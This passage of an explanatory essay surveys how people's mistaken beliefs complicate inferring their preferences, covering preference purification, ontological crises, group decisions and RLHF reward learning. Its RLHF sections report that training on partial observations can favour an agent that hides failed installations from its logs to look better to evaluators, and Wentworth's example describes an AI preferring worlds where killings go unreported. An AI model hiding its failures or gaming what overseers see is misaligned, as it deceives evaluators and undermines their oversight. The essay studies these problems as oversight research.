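A deeper objection is that correcting someone's mistakes may not reveal what she really wants, because there may be no settled preference underneath. Some economists try to work out what people would have chosen without their mistakes, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the whole approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). One version of it, by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, closely resembles the assistant's task. They infer a person's beliefs from her bets, compare those beliefs with the actual frequencies, and, where the two differ, work out what she would have chosen with correct beliefs.

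Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several energy companies sell exactly the same gas at different prices, a customer who pays too much because the tariffs are confusing has made an error. The options have an objective ranking, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But in a well-known experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at twice as much, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

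Infante and colleagues make the same point with a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. A manager who wants to give Joe what he would really prefer has to imagine Joe without his limitations. They call this improved Joe SuperReasoner, and give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health, but these facts may not determine how much health the enjoyment is worth. If they don't, he can choose whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. Purification assumes that Joe contains a rational agent who has already decided, but psychologists have found no such agent.

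Informing people raises this problem too. An assistant has to put one fact first, and the commuter may choose differently if she hears "the bridge jams one morning in four" than if she hears "the bridge is clear three mornings in four". If she has no settled preference, her informed choice partly reflects the assistant's wording.

Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to judge people's interests when their choices are inconsistent, have several replies. One is Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method, which doesn't require a complete set of hidden preferences. As Thoma explains it, the analyst first discards choices that clearly rest on a misunderstanding. In the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Joe never takes liquorice, wherever it stands, the method ranks everything else on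 the counter above it. If he switches between chocolate and bananas depending on their position, it ranks neither above the other.

This would help the assistant with the commuter, because it excludes the choices she made under a false belief about the bridge and keeps those she made when she could see the traffic. It doesn't fully settle what to do for Joe, so the assistant would need another rule, such as following his most recent request. It also doesn't help with the mug, because neither group of students had misunderstood anything.

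*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) argues that this method needs no inner rational agent. As Sugden reports the argument in a response to critics, the method corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves people's basic likes and dislikes alone. Sugden accepts this for simple cases. For example, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, when it actually contains pears. If she had looked inside both boxes, she would have picked the red one, which contains apples, so it is reasonable to say that the red box is better for her.

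In a study of compound interest, Bernheim and colleagues offered people pairs of identical investments, one described by its final payout and the other by its rate of interest. People who didn't understand compound interest often valued the two differently. The researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as the reliable one. Sugden rejects this because he sees the two descriptions as like two languages, neither more correct than the other. An ordinary person doesn't first calculate the payout and then decide how much she values it, so there may be no false belief about the payout to correct.

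This dispute depends partly on whether Norma has a particular sum in mind, which researchers could check. At 7% a year, $1,000 grows to $1,967 in ten years. If Norma says she expects $1,700, the simple-interest figure, she has a false belief of the same kind as the commuter's, and correcting it changes what she thinks she is buying. If she has no figure in mind and just feels that 7% sounds modest, Sugden is right that the correction replaces her way of judging with someone else's.

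Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel but limits how much information an agent may assume. If a person who enjoys reading would lose interest once she knew everything ever published, it doesn't follow that an agent should take her books away now. Thoma holds that corrected preferences must start from what the person currently cares about and preserve her basic concerns. Sugden answers that what people care about may also shift with the situation. A further reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, holds that purification needs only a standard of consistency that people's attitudes ought to meet, not a hidden reasoner who already meets it. That avoids the odd psychology of a hidden reasoner, but the student who values a mug at both $7.12 and $3.12 could become consistent by giving up either figure.

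Sugden's objection is strongest when the choice is between ends, such as pleasure and health, and weakest when the person has a definite false belief about a means. The commuter's belief about the bridge is a false belief about a means, as is the employees' belief that the high-deductible health plan covered fewer doctors.

### Valuing things that may not exist

The commuter and the assistant disagree about how often the bridge jams, but both believe the bridge exists. Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. People care about many things they infer but cannot directly observe, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and a reward function defined over them may have no meaning in a different model.

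An AI can't avoid the difficulty by aiming for outcomes that look good to people. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where killings go unreported. But people want the killings not to happen, whether or not they would find out. To act on that preference, the AI must identify which part of its own model corresponds to what they care about. If it plans with people's model of the world instead, it will predict badly wherever that model is wrong.

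Suppose a widow leaves supper out every night for her husband's ghost and asks a household robot to take over. None of the assistant's three options handles this case well.

- If the robot uses its own beliefs, nothing it does affects the ghost, so that part of her reward drops out of its plans, like the commuter's love of sunshine. It stops making the supper to save food.
- If it uses hers, it makes the supper. It would also throw away her heart tablets if she became convinced that the ghost disapproved of them.
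- If it tells her that there are no ghosts, she may not believe it. She may also decide that the supper was a way of remembering her husband, and want it to continue.

A technical answer is to translate the reward from one model to the other. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) develops a method for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one, and the same method could in principle translate a person's reward into an agent's model. It looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. For example, translating the present state from the new model into the old one, taking an action there and translating the result back should predict what the action does in the new model. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The method searches for the maps that minimise the total KL divergence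 between these predictions and the correct ones.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, which is the desired result.

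A slightly different goal is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third square of four, the same map would give the fourth square of the longer corridor a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. But the third square of four is both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different squares, and the old goal doesn't specify which one mattered. The map gives the higher value to the second from the right because that makes the models match best, but this may have nothing to do with why the agent wanted to stand there.

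The method also can't represent the discovery that something doesn't exist. It maps every state of the new model to a probabilistic mixture of states in the old one, so it would map a world without ghosts to a mixture of states where ghosts are contented and states where they are unhappy. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models.

The problem is less severe for most of what people value. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different picture of the world would notice trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. An agent can combine its own beliefs about such a pattern with the person's reward. If there is no such pattern, the widow is a better source than any map for what should replace the ghost, so the agent has reason to inform her gently and keep making the supper in the meantime.

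### Several people with different beliefs

When an agent acts for several people, an option they all prefer can be the wrong choice if their beliefs conflict. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a counterexample to the Pareto principle, the seemingly obvious rule that the agent should choose what everyone prefers. Two men can fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. A man who gives himself a probability p of winning expects p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, which is positive if p is above 83.3%. Each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so both want to fight. They can't both be right, and whoever wins, their two values add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call off the duel.

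People sometimes agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons, which Mongin (2017) calls spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues propose that unanimity should bind society only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that this weaker rule holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to one. Earlier theorems had shown that the full Pareto principle rules out such averaging unless one person dictates the result or people's views are suitably alike.

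The first step of the proof shows how agreement about probabilities carries over to society. Suppose everyone puts the chance of rain at one half. Then everyone is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so its probability of rain must also be one half. With equal weights, society gives each duellist an even chance, values the duel at −2 for each, and so calls it off.

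Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation (2024)* describes "complementary ignorance", where people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose two commuters share a car, and each starts with even odds of a jam on the bridge. Each then hears a separate report of a jam, from a source that is right 70% of the time, and now puts the chance at 70%. Both prefer the bridge whenever a jam is less than 80% likely, so they agree to take it. If they had shared their reports, they would have put the chance at 84.5% and taken the tunnel.

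Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about bets. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but no robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can give them both 27.

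Their theorem describes every policy that is efficient, in the sense that no other would make one person expect more without making another expect less. At each point, the agent chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁ + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each person's original beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that each person would now expect. The agent therefore judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, updated on what it has seen. It also gives more weight to people whose beliefs predicted well. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, hers is now nine times his. Giving her all of it scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so she gets it all.

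The shift can be extreme. Suppose two sisters share a self-driving car. One is certain that the bridge jams on 75% of mornings, and the other is certain that it jams on 25%, which is correct. Every clear morning triples the second sister's weight relative to the first's, and every jam cuts it to a third. After 20 mornings with five jams, the second sister's wishes count 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as much as the first's. These weights apply to everything the car does, including which sister it collects first when it rains. The first sister would have agreed to the arrangement because she expected the weight to shift towards her. If she had allowed at least a 10% chance that her sister was right, the ratio could never have passed ten to one.

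Like the duel, the cake deal depends on incompatible beliefs. It produces a total of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is unobjectionable because tastes can't be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. They would count a deal as an improvement only if everyone could prefer it under a single set of beliefs. The cake deal fails this test because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

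Critch and Russell ask what people would agree to beforehand, which matters if they can refuse to share an agent, while Gilboa and colleagues ask what is best for them as a group, which matters more to an agent that already serves them. The first sister would be better off if someone showed her the traffic records before she signed. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that each person already knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change her mind, and they suggest further work on helping people share information first.

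They hope arrangements like this will persuade rival countries to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. But the arrangement works only if the parties keep to it after the bets are settled, and by then the system could be doing little for a country that forecast badly.

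## Beliefs behind the feedback used to train AI systems

Companies that train AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rely partly on people's judgements of what the systems do. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator sees two outputs, such as two answers to a question or two recordings of a robot, and picks the better one. Engineers assume softmax choice, so the log-odds of her picking output A over output B equal G(A) − G(B), where G is the total reward she attaches to an output. They fit a reward model, usually a neural network that predicts G, by making the recorded picks as likely as possible. Then they train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly under this model. This is the same inference Rust made about Zurcher, but from stated preferences instead of engine replacements, so it also needs an assumption about what the evaluator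 believed.

Comparisons do have one advantage over other behaviour. If the evaluator sees everything that matters, she doesn't have to predict anything. Her choice probabilities then reveal every difference in G, and so determine G up to a constant, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Suppose an app asks the commuter to compare two completed journeys, one of 30 minutes through the tunnel and one of 20 minutes over the bridge. With no taste for tunnels, she prefers the tunnel journey 12% of the time, whatever she believes about jams. But if the app asks her to compare the two routes before she sets off, she picks the tunnel 73% of the time, and we again can't tell whether this reflects a taste for tunnels or a belief about jams. Evaluators of AI systems often have to make this second kind of judgement.

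### Beliefs about the world

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether changing people's beliefs about how the world works changes the feedback they give. In their experiment, 211 people planned routes for a cartoon elf who had to cross a grid dotted with holes to reach a cookie. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw whether their plans worked, so they couldn't learn from the results.

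The researchers randomly assigned each person to a grassy or an icy setting, and later to one of two messages. One message described the ground as stable and the edges of the holes as safe, while the other described the tiles as extremely slippery and sloping towards the holes. Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the edge, and gave feedback in three games. They chose between two routes, dragged parts of a planned route elsewhere, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to stop and replan. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than the best routes for stable ground.

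A learner that ignored these beliefs could badly misread the feedback. In the model of slippery ground, a person loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and has a one-in-three chance of falling on any tile beside a hole. Someone who believes this should accept a detour of up to about 33 extra steps to avoid one such tile. If the ground is actually stable and the learner's model reflects that, the learner would infer that the person strongly dislikes edges.

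The researchers used mediation analysis to measure how much of the messages' effect on feedback passed through beliefs. They multiplied the message's effect on the slipping rating by the rating's effect on feedback. The remaining effect is the rest of the message's effect on feedback. The table gives the effects of the "stable" message compared with the "slippery" one, in standard deviations.

| Setting | Message on belief | Belief on feedback | Effect through belief | Remaining effect |
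|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 | −0.662 |

The average effect through belief was −0.460, with a 95% interval from −0.649 to −0.283. The belief rating accounts for about 55% of the message's total effect on grass and 33% on ice. The rest may also reflect beliefs, since one question with five possible answers is a crude measure of them. But some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to limit this by describing the ground instead of telling people which routes to choose.

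Because participants were assigned messages at random, the study is strong evidence that the messages changed the feedback. It is weaker evidence that they did so by changing beliefs, because the researchers measured beliefs and didn't assign them at random. For example, a cautious person might both expect more slips and prefer longer detours, although the analysis adjusts for a rating and a route that each participant gave before seeing the message.

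The effect did not differ significantly between the three games, so replacing comparisons with corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem. But with only about 100 people in each setting, the study could have missed moderate differences. About 97% of participants had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. People who evaluate AI systems for a living may know their subject better, and their misunderstandings are likely to be subtler than confusing safe ground with deadly ground.

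### Beliefs about the agent's abilities

An evaluator can understand the world perfectly and still misjudge the system she is helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. If the evaluator assumes the car will drive perfectly, she prefers the cliff road. A car trained to follow this preference may go over the edge if it steers imperfectly.

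The simplest models of feedback add up the rewards shown in a clip. A later model, based on regret, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one, assuming perfect behaviour from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever the evaluator expects of the agent. In their model, the score of a clip is

S = Σ β^t [ Q̂(s_t, a_t) − V̂(s_t) ]

and the evaluator chooses between clips by softmax on these scores. Q̂ is the value of taking an action if the agent then behaves as she expects, and V̂ is the value of the state under the same expectation.

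Suppose an agent can make a safe move worth 0 points or a risky move, after which it chooses between an action that wins a point and one that loses a point. An evaluator who expects the agent to find the winning action 90% of the time values the risky move at 0.8 points and prefers it in 69% of comparisons. If the trained agent finds the winning action only 40% of the time, the risky move is worth −0.2 points.

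Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge with in mind the best agent their feedback could produce, which may be far from perfect. They prove that if an evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − β), where β is the discount factor. An error of δ can make her prefer that action only to alternatives that are better by less than δ. The agent therefore loses at most δ each time it reaches the state where she misjudged the action, and its discounted visits to that state add up to at most 1 / (1 − β). With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

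The proof assumes noiseless preferences and an agent that can learn what to do in each state separately. When there are several errors, the paper sets δ to the largest one. This seems too optimistic when an evaluator underrates the best action and overrates another in the same state, because the two errors together could nearly double the loss.

In simulations on a simple grid, the researchers trained agents that moved at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, using feedback from simulated evaluators who assumed one of these rates. Evaluators who assumed the right rate produced the best agent in three cases out of four. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which scored 3.11 when evaluators thought it made no random moves and 1.47 when they knew the true rate.

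The study also included an experiment with real people, using a driving simulator. One group first watched a car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was quicker and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

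The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, with most of the others excluded for failing attention checks, and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. It is also hard to tell whether the crash lowered people's opinion of that car or just reminded them that driving is dangerous. People who had seen the crash expressed more concern about the car's safety when the researchers asked which skills it should learn. This suggests their opinion of the car had changed, but a general fear of accidents could have produced similar answers.

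Even an accurate belief about an agent can lead to a wrong reward. If the car does drive badly, the evaluator is right to discourage it from overtaking. But a reward model based only on what the clips show will treat this as a dislike of overtaking. If engineers keep using that model after the car has improved, the car will stay behind slow traffic even when it could overtake safely.

### Beliefs about what the agent did

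Evaluators often see only part of an agent's work. They may see a final report but not the web pages it draws on, or be given a log too long to read. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and colleagues mention, some people watching a simulated robot hand thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the hand.

When evaluators see only part of what happened, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to look good to them. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent installing two pieces of software, the second of which may fail to install. The agent can stop after the first, try the second and log any error, or try the second and suppress the error message. The evaluator sees only the log, so if it doesn't mention the second installation, she can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure.

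Suppose the outcomes are worth the following amounts to her:

- both installations succeed: 11;
- the agent stops after the first: 1;
- the second fails and the log says so: −4;
- the second fails and the agent hides it: −5.

The second installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention the second installation, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, so she values that log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2.

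| What the agent does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first installation | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's feedback selects the agent that hides errors, although she would rather have the one that logs them. Hiding errors gets the agent better feedback unless, on seeing a log with no errors, she is more than 83% sure that the agent has hidden a failure.

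A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that if the log shows nothing about it, a failure was hidden. The agent should stop after the first installation. Stopping is worth 1, but she values it at −4.4. Attempting the second installation with any errors visible is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, so that she does not suspect it of hiding a failure.

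Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them is present whenever the agent that looks best to the evaluator isn't the best, provided that what she sees depends only on what happened. On average, the apparent value of an agent's behaviour equals its true value, plus her overestimates, minus her underestimates. The best-looking agent has a higher apparent value than the truly best one but a lower true value, so she must overestimate its value more or underestimate it less. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because training favours whatever looks good.

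### Modelling what evaluators believe

If engineers knew what the evaluator believed when she saw each log, they could account for those beliefs when inferring her reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had produced poor behaviour. The corrected version produced the best behaviour in three of them.

The method failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's feedback can't show whether she values the two kinds of success differently. A reward that scores success higher when errors are suppressed fits her feedback perfectly, and makes hiding errors look worthwhile. One of the three successes involved the same kind of ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small mistake about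 the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

No one reading a long log assigns a probability to every history that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features. An evaluator judges a piece of code by how strongly she believes each feature is present, multiplied by how much she likes that feature. One of their examples is code with security holes that she fails to notice.

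Suppose a person rating code values a working program at 2 and a security hole at −5. She gives a working program with a hole −3 if she notices the hole and 2 if she doesn't. A learner that assumes she notices every hole has to fit both scores with a single number. If she notices half the holes, the best fit is the average, −0.5, which implies that a hole is worth only −2.5. If she misses nine holes in ten, the implied value of a hole shrinks to −0.5. A learner that is told which holes she missed recovers the true value of −5.

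If the person giving feedback never notices any security holes, her feedback contains no information about how much she minds them, and even a reward that favours them would fit it. But she only needs to notice some of them for her feedback to contain this information. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the reward if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that she sometimes believes she sees.

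This requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model, using its internal representations as the features. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, engineers could tell the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Lang and Forré offer no experiments and call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal. An early version of a model may miss different things than a tired programmer does, and then the inferred reward would be wrong again. Checking the imitation against people's choices may not help either, because some biases can't be detected from choices, such as the café visitor's misremembering of a quarter of her visits.

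Collecting more feedback doesn't remove errors that come from wrong beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* gives an error bound for the case where the learner's own beliefs are wrong. In that bound, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the sampling error but doesn't reduce the error from those beliefs. Any mistakes by the evaluators would add to the error.

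### Informing evaluators and showing them outcomes

A simpler remedy is to correct evaluators' beliefs before asking for their judgement. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the agent's known limitations and showing them clips of its current behaviour throughout training. They add that the clips should be representative, because clips that hid the agent's failures would manipulate evaluators instead of informing them.

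Both experiments suggest that informing evaluators is feasible, because a few sentences or a single video changed the feedback people gave. But neither team trained a system on that feedback, so there is no evidence yet that informing evaluators produces a better system. The simulated agent did better when evaluators overrated it, which is a reason to test this approach before relying on it.

Showing evaluators the final outcome helps more, because they no longer have to predict it. If the commuter compares completed journeys, her false belief about the bridge has no effect. However, some outcomes take years to arrive, and anyone who simulates them has to rely on their own beliefs about the world. A single outcome can also mislead, because reckless overtaking usually ends well. A reward learned from outcomes therefore gives good results only if the agent knows how often each outcome occurs.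 Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the agent try the action that would prove her wrong. Where a full check is possible but laborious, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few fully informed judgements with many that take less effort.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, 2024) studies comparisons of unfinished clips as another way to separate people's goals from their possibly false beliefs about what happens next. Suppose the commuter sees two five-minute clips, one ending at the tunnel entrance and the other at the approach to the bridge. Nothing in the clips favours either, but she expects the rest of the tunnel journey to be quicker, so she prefers the tunnel clip 73% of the time. A learner that counted only what the clips show would infer that she likes being at tunnel entrances.

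The learner could instead assume that she judges an unfinished clip by adding her own estimate of the rest of the journey. If k is her taste for tunnels and q is the probability she gives to a jam on the bridge, her log-odds of preferring the tunnel are k − 2 + 4q for unfinished clips. For completed journeys of 30 minutes by tunnel and 20 by bridge, they are k − 2, because she can see that the bridge was clear. She prefers the completed tunnel journey 12% of the time, which gives log-odds of −2, so k is 0. Her preference for the unfinished tunnel clip gives log-odds of 1, so q must be 0.75. The two kinds of comparison together identify the correct row of her table, which observing her commute could not do, however long the learner watched.

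But this works only if she judges a completed journey by how it turned out. The regret model assumes people judge decisions instead. If the commuter thinks the driver who took the bridge made a bad choice and got lucky, she may still prefer the tunnel journey 73% of the time. The learner would then conclude that she likes tunnels enough to travel 15 extra minutes for one, and that she thinks the bridge never jams.
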